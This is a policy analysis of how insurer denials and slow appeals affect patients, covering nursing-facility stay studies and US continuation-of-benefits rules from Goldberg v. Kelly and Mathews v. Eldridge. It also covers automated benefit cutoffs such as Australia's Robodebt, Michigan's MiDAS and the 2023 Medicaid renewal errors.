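The American Medical Association reports that in its latest survey of 1,000 practicing physicians, 95% said prior authorization delays necessary care, and 26% said it had led to a serious adverse event for one of their patients. Medical Economics (2026) adds that 20% reported a hospitalization and 22% a life-threatening event. In addition, 79% said that patients abandon treatment because of authorization problems, though the Texas Medical Association's *Prior Auth Still Adversely Affecting Physicians Despite Health Insurers’ Pledge* explains that this includes doctors who answered only "sometimes".

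The survey's percentages are of doctors, not patients, so they are consistent with very different rates of serious events. Practices handle an average of 40 authorization requests per physician each week, or about 2,000 a year. If 26 of every 100 doctors each saw one serious event a year, that would be one event for every 7,700 requests. If they each saw one a month, it would be one for every 640.

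The AMA campaigns against prior authorization, which takes up a lot of its members' time, and the doctors it surveys decide for themselves whether a delay caused harm. Their answers also seem to depend on the question. While 20% said that prior authorization had led to a patient's hospitalization, 32% named hospitalizations when asked about wasted health care resources. The survey also doesn't separate slow approvals from refusals, or refusals that were later reversed from those that stood.

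The survey gives little reason to think that serious harm is becoming more common. Healio's *AMA* (2024) describes an earlier round in which 24% of doctors reported a serious adverse event and 7% reported a death. The rise from 24% to 26% could easily be due to chance in surveys of this size.

### When a copayment ends the stay

Many patients in traditional Medicare leave a nursing facility on day 20, the last free day. Researchers can use these discharges to study what happens when money, rather than health, ends a stay. The copayment that starts on day 21 was a little over $150 a day when they studied its effects.

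Werner, Konetzka and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of Medicare copayments for skilled nursing facilities*, used the fact that the 20 free days can cover more than one stay. A patient who used 12 of them before going back to hospital has only eight left when she enters a facility again. They studied 291,134 such admissions between 2012 and 2016. For every free day a patient had already used, her new stay was about 0.3 days shorter. They estimated that shortening a stay by one day raised the chance of readmission by 1.5 percentage points within 30 days of leaving hospital, and by 0.9 points within 30 days of leaving the nursing facility.

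The smaller estimate, 0.9 points, is probably more reliable. The sample includes only patients who left by day 40 of their benefit period, so a patient who arrived on day 35 is included only if she left within about five days. Some patients leave that soon because they return to hospital. Late arrivals could therefore have short stays and many readmissions even if the copayment harmed nobody. The smaller estimate avoids part of this problem by excluding people who went straight from the facility to hospital. Patients in the sample were also unusually ill, averaging almost six other conditions, compared with fewer than four among nursing-facility patients generally.

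A second team studied the same copayment and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They found no increase in hospitalizations, deaths or fall injuries, even where stays were more than a week shorter, according to Home Health Care News' *Shorter SNF Stays Could Mean More Room for Home Based Care* (2021). Many of the patients went home without home health care. Brian McGarry, one of the researchers, concluded that these discharges were mostly "late, so to speak". McKnight's Long-Term Care News reports that deaths fell slightly, while falls and readmissions rose by amounts that could be due to chance.

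The studies may disagree partly because their patients differed, since everyone in the 2019 sample had already used part of their benefit on an earlier stay. But neither study closely resembles an insurer's denial. A patient who faces a copayment can buy three more days for about $450 if she can't yet manage the stairs at home. After a denial, she would owe the facility's full rate for those days, or $1,350 at the $450 a day used in earlier examples. A denial therefore probably sends home more people who badly need to stay than a copayment does.

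*The Value of an Additional Day of Post-acute Care* (Werner, Coe and colleagues, 2023) estimates the value of an extra day in a nursing facility. It uses differences between counties, since stays tend to get shorter where more people join Medicare Advantage, even for traditional Medicare patients, whose stays no private plan manages. On average, an extra day reduced readmissions only slightly, and the savings didn't cover its cost. The benefit was largest for the most medically complex patients and for patients whose stays were shorter for reasons other than health. Those two groups are probably the closest match to patients whose coverage an insurer ends too soon.

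*Postacute Care for Medicare Advantage Enrollees Who Switched to Traditional Medicare* covers 4,613 hospitalizations of retired state employees in Ohio, some of whom moved to traditional Medicare when their mandatory Medicare Advantage plan ended. After the switch, they received more intensive post-acute care, but their 30-day readmissions and deaths did not change. Because the retirees didn't choose when the plan would end, this is better evidence than an ordinary comparison of the two programs. But the study is too small to rule out a rare harm, and 30 days is a short time to see whether someone recovers the ability to live alone.

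### Shorter stays in Medicare Advantage

The largest comparison of Medicare Advantage with traditional Medicare favors Medicare Advantage. Roy, Hutchins and colleagues (2025), in *Postacute Care Use and Outcomes Among Medicare Advantage vs Traditional Medicare Beneficiaries*, began with 7.3 million patients hospitalized in 2015 or 2021. They matched similar people in traditional Medicare to those likely to have joined Medicare Advantage because of its rapid growth, then compared how each group's results changed between the two years.

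Nursing-facility stays shortened in both programs, but by 6.3 more days in Medicare Advantage. Relative to the trend in traditional Medicare, Medicare Advantage readmissions within 100 days were 1.5 percentage points lower and deaths were 0.3 points lower. Nursing-facility patients in Medicare Advantage were also 2.7 points more likely to gain independence in everyday tasks such as dressing and eating. These results are strong evidence that shorter stays do not generally make patients worse off.

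These findings are weaker evidence that the insurers' methods made patients better off, because the matched groups changed over time. In the Medicare Advantage group, the share of people who also had Medicaid fell from 44% in 2015 to 21% in 2021. In the traditional Medicare group, it fell only from 20% to 12%. Patients with more money tend to recover better, so some of the apparent improvement may come from the change in who was in the group. Roy and colleagues adjusted for Medicaid and many other differences, but they couldn't adjust for anything missing from the records, such as whether a patient had a daughter living nearby.

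People also become more likely to leave Medicare Advantage as their care needs grow, according to *New Study Finds Medicare Advantage Beneficiaries More Likely to Leave Plans*, a statement from the nursing-home trade group AHCA/NCAL. That can make the patients who remain look healthier. Werner and her coauthors raised the same problem about earlier research on hip fractures, in which Medicare Advantage patients did better despite shorter stays. Skilled Nursing News' *Despite Shorter Stays, Medicare Advantage Improved Skilled Nursing Outcomes* (2018) reports that these patients' readmission rate was 1.2 percentage points lower and their rate of successful return home was 3.2 points higher.

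Roy and colleagues also excluded two groups who may have the most to lose: people who had another hospital, nursing-facility or home health stay in the previous 100 days, and people who went first to inpatient rehabilitation or a long-term care hospital.

The study's 100 days begin when a patient leaves hospital, so it doesn't count harm to patients still in hospital waiting for approval. Those waits may be long. LeadingAge cites research by NORC at the University of Chicago in which Medicare Advantage members spent two to nine days longer in hospital before moving to post-acute care. A separate study, described in AJMC's *Medicare Advantage Patients More Likely to Experience Extended Hospital Stays Post COVID-19* (2025), estimated the extra hospital time at 1.8 million bed days in 2022. NORC didn't test whether prior authorization caused the longer stays, and a shortage of nursing-facility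 beds could also be a cause. Whatever the cause, some of the nursing-facility days that Medicare Advantage appears to save may be days that patients spent in hospital instead.

Patients gave a less favorable account of Medicare Advantage. *Postacute Care Services Use and Outcomes Among Traditional Medicare and Medicare Advantage* (Achola, Stevenson and Keohane, 2023) used interviews with 2,357 people who had received post-acute care. In Medicare Advantage, 63.1% said their functioning improved while they were receiving care, compared with 71.7% in traditional Medicare. Among people whose care had ended, the gap was only about two points and could have been due to chance. Nearly half of those interviewed had only outpatient care, and the researchers didn't interview nursing-home residents, so the study has limited bearing on nursing-facility denials.

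There is less evidence about naviHealth itself. An industry representative told reporters for KFF Health News' *Nursing Home Surprise* that stays had become shorter since companies like naviHealth arrived, but length of stay does not measure how patients fared. Insurers hired naviHealth at different times, so researchers could compare readmissions, deaths and function before and after each contract began, using plans that never hired it as controls. UnitedHealthcare would be difficult to study this way because the pandemic began within a year of when it started using naviHealth in July 2019.

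### How an average can hide severe harm

Roy and colleagues measured readmissions and deaths among everyone who had been in hospital, most of whom received no post-acute care, so their results could miss harm from wrongly ended coverage. Of every 1,000 Medicare Advantage patients in the 2021 group, about 162 went to a nursing facility. If insurers wrongly ended coverage for 5% of them, or eight people, and four of the eight went back to hospital as a result, readmissions among the 1,000 would rise by 0.4 percentage points. An overall fall of 1.5 points could easily hide that rise. If one of the eight died as a result, deaths would rise by 0.1 points, which is too small a change to detect when the study's estimate ranged from a fall of 0.1 points to a fall of 0.6.

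By the same arithmetic, the 2019 copayment study conflicts with this one less than it first appears to. If each lost day raised readmissions by 0.9 points, losing 6.3 days would raise them by almost six points among nursing-facility patients, but by only about 0.9 points among all hospital patients. Readmissions could then fall by 1.5 points overall only if they fell by nearly three points among everyone else. That seems too large an improvement to expect from a change of insurance, and the better function among nursing-facility patients is also evidence against the 0.9-point effect. That effect is probably too high for a typical patient, even if it is right for some of the sickest.

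An average taken only among nursing-facility patients can also hide severe harm to some of them if most benefit from leaving. If 1,000 patients each went home six days earlier, the risk of readmission might fall by two percentage points for the 950 who were ready, preventing 19 readmissions, and rise by 20 points for the 50 who weren't, causing ten. A study would report nine fewer readmissions overall.

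Many people probably benefit from going home sooner, since the risk of infection is lower there and most patients want to be there. After day 20, an unnecessary week in a nursing facility may also cost a patient more than $1,000. Medicare pays for the extra time too. Werner and colleagues estimated in 2019 that each extra day added about $591 to the cost of the stay.

Removing insurers' checks altogether can be expensive. In 2014, South Carolina's Medicaid program stopped requiring prior authorization for rehabilitative behavioral health services. According to KFF Health News' *'Not Accountable to Anyone'*, weekly spending rose from $300,000 to $2 million as new providers rushed in, and the state referred some of them for fraud investigation. It later reinstated the requirement for specific services. Spending figures don't measure how many patients had previously gone without help they needed,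 but it is hard to believe that need itself increased almost sevenfold.

The averages therefore support shorter stays as a general policy much better than they support any particular denial. An insurer that is good at identifying the 950 will do more good than harm by sending people home sooner. An insurer that keeps everyone close to an average length of stay will also send home many of the 50, and its results may still look good.

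### Approvals that came too late

KFF Health News' *After Series of Denials, His Insurer Approved Doctor-Recommended Cancer Care* describes the case of Eric Tennant, who taught mine safety for the state of West Virginia. In 2023 doctors diagnosed him with a rare bile duct cancer that had already spread. Early in 2025 his oncologist recommended treating the largest tumor, in his liver, with histotripsy, a fairly new procedure that destroys tumors with focused ultrasound.

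In February and March, the state's insurance agency, its plan administrator UnitedHealthcare and an outside reviewer all refused to approve histotripsy for Tennant, saying it was not medically necessary. The treatment would have cost the family about $50,000, and they considered using their retirement savings. They appealed four times without success. In May the agency approved the procedure after journalists sent it questions about the case. Within a week Tennant was in hospital, where doctors prescribed medication that prevented him from having it. A scan in July showed that the cancer had spread further, and he died on 17 September, aged 58.

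The published accounts describe people and companies reviewing the request, including a UnitedHealthcare subsidiary and the outside reviewer, MES Peer Review Services, and none mentions an algorithm. MES gave its answer in March, so the formal appeals weren't especially slow. Tennant's approval was late because the reviewers kept denying the request, and a faster process would not have changed their decisions.

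It is uncertain whether the refusals were wrong. UnitedHealthcare said there was no evidence that histotripsy worked as well as the alternatives, and that nobody knew its effect on survival. The family never expected a cure, but they hoped for more time and a long break from chemotherapy. "It may not have changed the outcome," said his widow, Becky Tennant, who blames the insurer for taking away the chance to find out. The delay did deprive him of that chance, but nobody can tell how much longer he would have lived.

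Unlike Tennant's case, Frances Walter's involved an algorithm. Ross and Herman found that naviHealth's assessments of whether she still qualified for coverage repeatedly cited the algorithm's predictions about her recovery. The judge ruled in her favor, but too late to restore the weeks of care she had needed.

Other patients never got a reversal. Alexander Schrift, a 35-year-old with a brain tumor, died less than two months after his insurer refused to pay for ribociclib, a breast cancer drug that researchers considered promising for his type of tumor. As with histotripsy, no one can know whether the drug would have helped him.

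Lost care seems more closely linked to harm in the case of Jeff Hall, a Florida man paralyzed from the neck down by Guillain-Barré syndrome. When he reached his plan's limit on days in a rehabilitation hospital, he had to move to a nursing facility that provided less care. Within six days he worsened so much that he went to an emergency room and ended up on a ventilator. Hall believes the move set his recovery back by months. His condition might have worsened anyway, but the short interval makes his explanation plausible. The same is true of Carol Clemens's fall, but not of Mrs. S's amputation.

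### The study nobody has done

No government agency or private group counts the people harmed by prior authorization, according to KFF Health News. Nobody has compared the health of people whose denials were reversed quickly with that of people whose denials were reversed slowly, so the harm done by each additional day of waiting is unknown.

Simply comparing patients' outcomes after fast and slow reversals would be misleading. Reviewers handle urgent cases first, so the patients who get the fastest reversals are often the sickest, and speed could appear to be bad for them. Looking only at successful appeals would add a second error. Patients who die before a decision would be left out, so long waits would look safer than they are.

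A better study would follow everyone who appealed, starting on the day of the denial, and compare patients whose waits differed for reasons unrelated to their health. For example, someone whose insurer refuses a nursing-facility stay on a Friday may wait longer than someone refused on a Tuesday, because fewer people work at the weekend. Researchers could compare the two groups' deaths, readmissions and ability to live at home after 90 days. They would have to check that hospitals don't send sicker patients' requests on Fridays, and that weekend staffing doesn't harm patients in other ways. They could check this by looking at patients whose requests the insurer approved immediately on the same days, since those patients would go through the same weekend without an appeal.

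There are probably enough cases for a study. If 22% of the faster group and 25% of the slower group returned to hospital, a study would need about 3,100 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Large insurers reversed 2,313 nursing-facility denials in June 2024 alone. A weekend's wait might change the rate by only one percentage point. Detecting that would take about 27,000 people in each group, and reaching that number would take roughly two years at the June rate. The study would need somewhat longer because some appeals fail, and the researchers would have to follow those patients too.

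CMS already holds records of hospital stays, deaths and nursing-facility assessments for both traditional Medicare and Medicare Advantage. To link them to appeals, it would need the dates of each patient's denials and reversals, which insurers could supply from their own files. If reviewers can't decide every case quickly, CMS could also choose by lottery which equally urgent appeals they take first. That would give the clearest evidence of whether waiting harms patients, without making any group wait longer on average than it does now.

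## When benefits continue during an appeal

A slow appeal does much less harm if the person keeps receiving the benefit until the appeal is decided. Under this arrangement, called continuation pending appeal, the denial takes effect only after the appeal fails, so a person who wins never loses the benefit. US law guarantees continuation for only some benefits. Two Supreme Court decisions from the 1970s set the constitutional minimum.

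### Goldberg v. Kelly

In the late 1960s, New York City could stop a person's welfare payments on seven days' notice. Recipients could send a written statement to a senior official, but they couldn't appear in person or question the witnesses against them. If the official agreed with the cut, payments stopped immediately. A full hearing came later, and anyone who won it received back pay.

Twenty recipients sued. One of them, Juan DeJesus, had lost his payments for refusing drug counseling, though he said he didn't use drugs. The payments resumed the day after he filed his complaint, without anyone settling whether he was right.

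In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court held that New York City had to offer a hearing before it stopped welfare payments. The Constitution forbids states to take property without due process of law, and the justices treated welfare as a legal entitlement rather than charity. They reasoned that back pay would not protect people without savings, because a wrongful cut took away "the very means by which to live while he waits". The cut also made the decision harder to fight, since recipients had to spend their time finding food and shelter. The hearing could be informal, but recipients had to be able to speak, question witnesses and bring a lawyer if they had one. A state that wanted to hold only one hearing could keep paying benefits until the full hearing, which is how continuation usually works today.

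The majority accepted that the state would pay some ineligible people in the meantime and would probably never recover the money. Justice Hugo Black argued in dissent that the ruling would hurt other poor people. If officials couldn't easily stop payments, he said, they would investigate new applicants exhaustively before approving them, and many would "remain destitute" while they waited. Black offered no evidence that agencies would do this, but an agency that can't quickly correct a mistaken approval does have a reason to approve more slowly.

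### Mathews v. Eldridge

Black also expected later cases to extend the new right until payments had to continue through every stage of court review. Instead, the Supreme Court limited the right six years later. George Eldridge had been receiving disability insurance, which workers fund through payroll taxes, since 1968. In 1972 officials decided from medical reports that he was no longer disabled. They let him respond in writing, then stopped his benefits. He could have had a hearing afterward, but he sued for one beforehand. The justices allowed the suit even though he hadn't finished his administrative appeals.

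He lost by six votes to two. The opinion in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, reprinted in the Social Security Administration's *SSR 76-23c* (1976), set out three factors that courts still use to decide how much process the Constitution requires:

1. The private interest that the decision affects.
2. The risk of a wrong decision under the existing procedure, and how much additional safeguards would reduce it.
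3. The government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards.

*Goldberg* came before this test, but the table shows how the same factors lead to opposite results in the two cases.

| Factor | Welfare (*Goldberg*) | Disability insurance (*Mathews*) |
|---|---|---|
| Private interest | Money for food and rent, with nothing to fall back on | Income that savings, relatives or other aid may partly replace |
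| Risk of error | Higher, because disputes often depend on whether a witness is truthful | Lower, because disputes depend mainly on doctors' written reports |
| Government's interest | Cost of extra hearings and payments, which the recipient's need outweighs | Substantial cost, which could leave less money for other claimants |
| **Result** | Hearing before payments stop | Payments can stop before the hearing |

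The reasoning is weakest on how disabled workers would support themselves during an appeal. People who lost benefits waited more than a year for a hearing and a decision, and government figures from 1965 showed that half of disabled workers' families had $940 or less in cash and investments. The majority expected welfare to help those who became destitute, but Supplemental Security Income (SSI), the federal welfare program for disabled people, used the same definition of disability, so workers whom officials no longer considered disabled couldn't start claiming it. About a quarter of disabled workers already received SSI and were entitled to a hearing before it stopped. The rest had to rely on food stamps and whatever state or local aid they could get.

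The parties also disagreed about how often officials were wrong. Eldridge's supporters cited the 58.6% success rate among people who appealed beyond the first review, while the government calculated that only 3.3% of all terminations were reversed at that later stage. Including reversals at the first review raised the government's figure to 12.2%. Like Medicare Advantage overturn rates, these numbers don't measure how often officials were wrong about people who never appealed. The majority gave the statistics little weight because people could submit new medical evidence on appeal.

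A nursing-facility patient's situation partly resembles both cases. She may have as much at stake as a welfare recipient, since missing therapy can leave her unable to walk, but her dispute depends on medical records, as Eldridge's did.

### Which benefits continue today

Congress and federal agencies can protect people more than the Constitution requires. In 1984 Congress let people on disability benefits choose to keep their payments through the first two stages of appeal, so someone in Eldridge's position today could keep the payments he lost in 1972. The Social Security Administration's Office of the Inspector General has audited these continued payments several times.

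The table compares the main rules.

| Benefit | What continues | Deadline for the person | Who pays if the appeal fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicaid run directly by a state | Existing services, when the state moves to cut them | Before the cut takes effect, usually at least 10 days after the notice | The state, which may recover the cost from the person |
| Medicaid managed care | Services the plan has already approved, if the approval hasn't expired | 10 days after the plan sends the notice, or the date of the cut if later | The plan, which may recover the cost if state policy allows |
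| Medicare hospital stay | Protection from the hospital's bill | The day of discharge | Not the patient, apart from ordinary copayments, until noon on the day after the decision |
| Medicare nursing-facility stay | Nothing beyond the date in the notice | Noon on the day after the notice, for the fast appeal | The patient |
| Employer plan | An approved course of treatment that the plan wants to cut short | No separate deadline, but the plan must give enough notice for an appeal to finish first | The federal rule has no repayment provision |
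| Marketplace plan | The same as an employer plan | The same as an employer plan | The same as an employer plan |
| Disability benefits | Monthly payments, when the agency finds that the person has recovered | 15 business days after the notice | The person, unless the agency waives the debt |

None of these rules covers a new request.

Medicaid's rules come closest to *Goldberg*. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Fair Hearings for Applicants and Beneficiaries* requires every state's hearing system to meet the standards in that decision. But a state can stop services before the hearing decision if the hearing shows that the only dispute is about law or policy. This exception could matter when a state adopts a new formula for allotting home care, because officials can argue that a person who objects to the result is really objecting to the policy.

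Several smaller programs have similar protection. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Program specific review process*, states that want to end a child's enrollment in the Children's Health Insurance Program must offer the child continued coverage. Plans that combine Medicare with Medicaid must continue previously approved services from either program while they review their own decision. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Continuation of benefits while the applicable integrated plan reconsideration is pending* applies state repayment rules only to Medicaid services that continue after that review, so patients don't have to repay the cost of services they receive during it.

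Medicare law treats hospital and nursing facility patients differently during an appeal. The difference is hard to justify medically, since patients in either setting may be in danger if they leave too soon.

In traditional Medicare, a nursing-facility patient's coverage still ends on the date in the notice, but the Code of Federal Regulations' *Procedures and Beneficiary Rights for Expedited Determinations and Reconsiderations* bars the facility from billing her for the disputed days until her fast appeal is over. If she loses and asks for a second review by noon the next day, the facility must also wait for that decision, which is due within 72 hours. In Medicare Advantage, the second review can take 14 days, and the regulation on FindLaw includes no pause in billing.

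The pause would have helped the stroke patient in the invented case, who went home because her family couldn't pay the daily rate. In traditional Medicare, they could have requested the second review on Friday morning and kept her in the facility over the weekend without paying anything yet. They would still have owed the money if she had lost, so they might have taken her home anyway for fear of the debt.

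For employer plans, the Labor Department's claims rules treat an early end to an approved course of treatment as a denial. If a plan has approved twelve therapy sessions and wants to stop after eight, it must warn the patient early enough for her to appeal and get an answer before the sessions stop. The Affordable Care Act extended this protection to marketplace plans and requires both employer and marketplace plans to keep covering the treatment while they decide the appeal, though some older plans are exempt. A request for a thirteenth session counts as a new claim. If her need is urgent and she asks at least 24 hours before the approved treatment runs out, the plan must answer within 24 hours, but it doesn't have to pay for the extra session while she appeals a refusal.

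### Why a first request gets no protection

Someone whose first request fails has no benefit to continue. Suppose two women each need 30 hours of home care a week, and a Medicaid plan wrongly decides that each should have 15. The woman who already receives 30 hours can keep them while she appeals, but the one applying for the first time gets 15 until she wins.

There are good reasons to treat the two women differently. The first has arranged her life around the care, and the plan has already found that she needs it. Nobody has yet made that finding for the second woman. If plans had to pay for everything they refused until an appeal ended, anyone could get months of care by asking for it and then appealing. But a doctor may have ordered the care for the second woman, and going without it could injure her just as badly.

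Most prior-authorization disputes are about care that has not started. Even if Medicare fully adopted Medicaid's rule for continuing benefits during an appeal, the rule would not help patients whose plans refuse to cover a nursing facility stay in the first place.

In Medicaid managed care, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Continuation of benefits while the MCO, PIHP, or PAHP appeal* requires plans to continue services during an appeal only if "the period covered by the original authorization has not expired". This condition also gives insurers a reason to approve care in short installments. A plan that approves a year of home care and ends it partway through may have to keep paying during an appeal. A plan that approves three months at a time can let the approval run out and treat the next three months as a new request. Short approvals can also have medical reasons, so they don't prove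 that a plan is avoiding the rule.

### Who asks for continuation

Nobody knows how many Medicaid patients use this right. States don't have to collect the figure. *Denials and Appeals in Medicaid Managed Care* (2024), a report by MACPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicaid, found that none of the state officials or insurers interviewed could describe any monitoring of it. MACPAC also held focus groups with 22 patients and caregivers who had appealed. Many didn't know that services could continue, and several learned of it only from a legal aid organization. Legal aid offices and similar groups recruited most of the participants, so awareness is probably even lower among other patients.

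The deadline is another obstacle. A patient in Medicaid managed care has 60 days to appeal but may have only ten to ask for services to continue, counted from when the plan sends the notice. Some of the people MACPAC interviewed said notices often arrived a week or more after the postmark. If a plan sends notice on 1 October of a cut that takes effect on 11 October, and the letter arrives on 8 October, the patient has three days to make the request. She can still appeal on 20 October, but her services will already have stopped, and a final decision can take about three months.

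The third obstacle MACPAC found is the fear of repayment. If an aide costs $1,000 a week, a patient who keeps the aide during a 13-week appeal and loses could face a $13,000 bill, which most people on Medicaid could not pay. Patients and their advocates told MACPAC that this risk discourages people from asking to keep their benefits, but the commission did not estimate how many. Its research found no case in which a plan had sought repayment. If such claims are as rare as this suggests, plans and states gain little from the right to seek repayment, while some patients give up care because they fear it. MACPAC recommends that notices mention repayment only in states that allow it.

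Poorer people may also be less likely to appeal a denial. MACPAC cites research by Miranda Yaver in which each additional $25,000 of annual income was associated with a 4% higher likelihood of appealing.

Continuation is much more common for disability benefits. The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Statutory Benefit Continuation for Disability Beneficiaries* (2023) examined appeals decided between March 2018 and February 2022. Of about 369,000 people who appealed a finding that they had recovered, about 36,000 (one in ten) received no payments during the appeal. A monthly check is easier to understand than a right to keep a service, and the agency sends people a form for choosing to keep it. The *Mathews* majority predicted that most people would take the "attractive option" of full benefits until a hearing, and this seems to have been right among those who appeal.

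The inspector general estimated that about 20,000 people requested continued payments and didn't receive them, losing almost $298 million, or about $15,000 each. One man returned every form within ten days of the date on his notice, but an employee processed them wrongly, and he and his child went without more than $17,000 during the appeal. Another person made the request late because the notice hadn't arrived on time. A judge accepted that explanation and allowed the appeal, but apparently nobody told the local office to restart the payments. The agency still required a paper form to request continued payments, although people could apply for the benefits online.

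### What continuation costs

The best cost figures also come from disability benefits. In the four years that the 2023 audit covered, the Social Security Administration paid about $2.7 billion to people who then lost their appeals. The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Statutory Benefit Continuation During the Appeals Process for Medical Cessations* (2017) put the figure at $682.5 million for an earlier period of almost three years, counting only people who lost before an administrative law judge.

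According to the 2017 audit, judges decided about 61,500 appeals and upheld the end of benefits in 80% of them. If the other 12,300 people won, the agency paid roughly $56,000 to people who lost for every person who won. That is a high cost, but without continued benefits each winner could have spent more than two years with no disability income. Whether the cost is too high depends on how much worse it is to leave a disabled person without money than to pay someone who has recovered.

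The auditors calculated that the agency would have avoided $336 million of the overpayments, almost half, if it had met its own target of 394 days for appeals. Appeals took an average of 766 days for people on disability insurance and 831 days for people on SSI. The agency didn't speed them up, even though continuing benefits shifts the cost of a slow appeal from the person to the program, which ought to encourage the program to hurry. After a similar audit in 2006, the agency declined to move these appeals ahead of other priority cases, and by 2017 they took about a fifth longer.

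By August 2016 the agency had collected about 2% of the $682.5 million and was still pursuing just over half. It can waive the debt of someone who appealed in good faith if repayment would be unfair or would defeat the purpose of the program. According to the Empire Justice Center, a New York legal aid organization, the agency now withholds half of a person's monthly benefit by default to recover most new overpayments of retirement and disability insurance. People who have just lost their benefits may have nothing to withhold, but the agency can collect the debt from their retirement benefits later. At $750 a month, half of a $1,500 pension, it would take almost two and a half years to repay $21,600, the average debt for disability insurance in the 2017 audit.

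Continuing benefits during an appeal would probably cost less in Medicaid, at least under the change that MACPAC wants. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that a longer deadline for requesting continuation would have no substantial effect on the federal budget. Fair hearing decisions are normally due within 90 days, so an unsuccessful appeal would also cost less than one that lasted two years.

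### Countries where an objection suspends the decision

Under German administrative law, filing an objection to a decision that burdens someone, or a lawsuit to annul it, normally suspends the decision. People don't have to request continuation separately, as they do in US disability programs and Medicaid managed care, so someone who files a valid appeal can't lose the benefit by missing a second deadline. The authority can order immediate enforcement when the public interest requires it, but it generally has to justify the order in writing, and a court can restore the suspension.

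German law makes large exceptions for social benefits, however. If a health or pension insurer withdraws an ongoing benefit, an objection suspends the withdrawal, but a later lawsuit doesn't automatically suspend it. Cuts to basic income support for jobseekers take effect at once, even if the person objects. This is nearly the reverse of American constitutional law, in which *Goldberg* protects subsistence payments and *Mathews* lets insurance benefits stop. One argument for the German exception is that the state can rarely recover money from people who need it to live. The *Goldberg* majority considered and rejected the same argument.

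In France and the Netherlands, challenging an official decision generally doesn't suspend it, so the person also has to ask a judge for a temporary order. A French judge can suspend a decision if the matter is urgent and there is serious doubt about its legality. This approach avoids paying everyone who appeals, but it requires people in urgent need to bring a second case while the first is pending.

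Like American continuation, German suspension doesn't help first-time applicants, because suspending a refusal doesn't create a benefit. However, a German social court can order an authority to pay provisionally if the applicant has a plausible claim and would otherwise suffer serious disadvantage. With such an order, the new applicant for home care could receive her 30 hours before the appeal ended, if she got her case before a judge in time.

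## Automated cutoffs of public benefits

Continuing a benefit during an appeal protects only people who know they can ask for it and can work out what to dispute. When a government computer system cuts off thousands of people at once, many of them can do neither.

Automated benefits systems go wrong in three main ways. If the rule is wrong, it produces the same error for everyone it applies to. If the rule is right but a record is wrong, for example because it contains another person's wages, the error affects one person or household. Even when the rule is right, an agency can explain its decisions so badly that people can't tell whether they have anything to contest. These faults often occur together, but they differ in how well an appeal can fix them. An appeal can correct a person's file fairly easily but can seldom correct a rule.

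### Averaged incomes in Australia and Michigan

Australia's Robodebt scheme is the clearest case of a wrong rule. Australians on welfare report their earnings every fortnight, and higher earnings reduce that fortnight's payment. From 2015 the government checked these reports against annual income figures from the tax office. The government typically divided the annual figure by 26 and compared the average with what the person had reported. If the average was higher, it presumed the person had hidden income and owed money, unless they could prove otherwise.

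Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 from July to December, lost her job, and lived on benefits from January to June. She correctly reported no earnings in those six months. Averaging her income over the year assigns A$1,000 to every fortnight, so she appears to have hidden A$13,000. The method could make this mistake about anyone whose income varied, as it usually does for people who move on and off welfare.

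The Australian government wrongly claimed about A$1.76 billion from roughly 433,000 people. The first letters gave them 21 days to confirm or correct their income online, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. Some letters went to old addresses, and people first learned of the debt when a collector contacted them or the government kept their tax refund. The government announced refunds in May 2020, so someone who paid in late 2016 had waited more than three years. A royal commission that reported in 2023 heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices. The commission was confident that there had been other such deaths.

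Michigan made a similar mistake with unemployment benefits. In October 2013 the state's unemployment agency began using MiDAS, a program that looked for discrepancies between claimants' statements and employers' records. Employers reported wages by the quarter, and the program could spread them evenly over the weeks, so a person who had worked for only part of a quarter could appear to have worked while claiming benefits. MiDAS then sent the person a questionnaire. If the person didn't answer within ten days, MiDAS could record a finding of fraud without an employee reviewing the case. The penalty was up to four times the overpayment, on top of repayment, so someone who had received $3,000 could owe $15,000 before interest.

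Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped checking because they had gone back to work. People had 30 days to appeal a fraud finding, but some learned of it only when the state took their wages or tax refunds. The agency later reviewed about 40,000 findings that MiDAS had made without staff involvement and concluded that 85% were wrong, as were 44% of another 22,600 in which staff had played some part. Unlike an overturn rate, these percentages measure how often the agency was wrong, because they include people who did not appeal as well as those who did.

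That makes about 44,000 wrong findings. The agency was still finishing its review in 2017, and many people waited two years or more for refunds. Some had already gone through bankruptcy. In 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a class action over the money it had seized.

### Winning one appeal at a time

Some people won appeals against Robodebt, but the scheme continued. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professer who sat on the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled that averaged income alone could not prove a debt. He decided several more cases the same way that year. The government didn't appeal the rulings or change the scheme. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, so the next person to appeal had no easy way to find out that it had already rejected the method.

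Individual appeals can do little against a wrong rule. Suppose a program wrongly cuts off 1,000 people a week, 5% of them appeal, every appeal succeeds, and each takes 12 weeks. After a year the program has cut off 52,000 people, and appeals have restored benefits to about 2,000. If the first successful appeal had also corrected the rule, 40,000 of the 52,000 would have kept their benefits. Faster appeals would help the 2,000, but most of the harm comes from the agency continuing to use the rule after losing an appeal.

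An agency can also avoid a general ruling by giving in to whoever sues. When Madeleine Masterton challenged her Robodebt in federal court in 2019, the government recalculated the debt as zero before a judge could rule on the method, and the scheme kept running. The government stopped raising debts from averaged income alone that November, days before it conceded in a second case that Deanna Amato's debt had no lawful basis.

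### Children dropped with their parents

In 2023, about half of US states dropped eligible children from Medicaid because their systems handled renewals by household instead of by person. Congress had barred states from ending most people's coverage during the pandemic, but states could begin removing people again in April 2023. Federal law requires a state to first try to renew coverage automatically, using data it already has. The state must do this for each person separately, because children qualify at higher family incomes than their parents do.

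Some systems checked the whole household together. If a father earned too much for adult coverage but his daughter still qualified, the system could renew neither of them and send the family a form. If the family didn't return it, the state ended the daughter's coverage too, although it already had the data to renew it without a form.

The family would have received advance notice and could have kept the daughter's coverage by requesting a hearing in time. But the reason given in the notice, that they hadn't returned the form, was true. Her parents had no reason to think they had grounds to appeal, because they wouldn't have been told that she should never have needed to return the form.

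CMS wrote to the states about the problem at the end of August 2023. Three weeks later it announced that 29 states and Washington, D.C., had made the error, and that nearly 500,000 people, many of them children, would regain coverage. It required the affected states to stop these terminations until they had fixed their systems. Some families got their coverage back within weeks, while others waited months. Medicaid can pay old bills, but that doesn't help a child who went without asthma medicine because her parents couldn't afford it.

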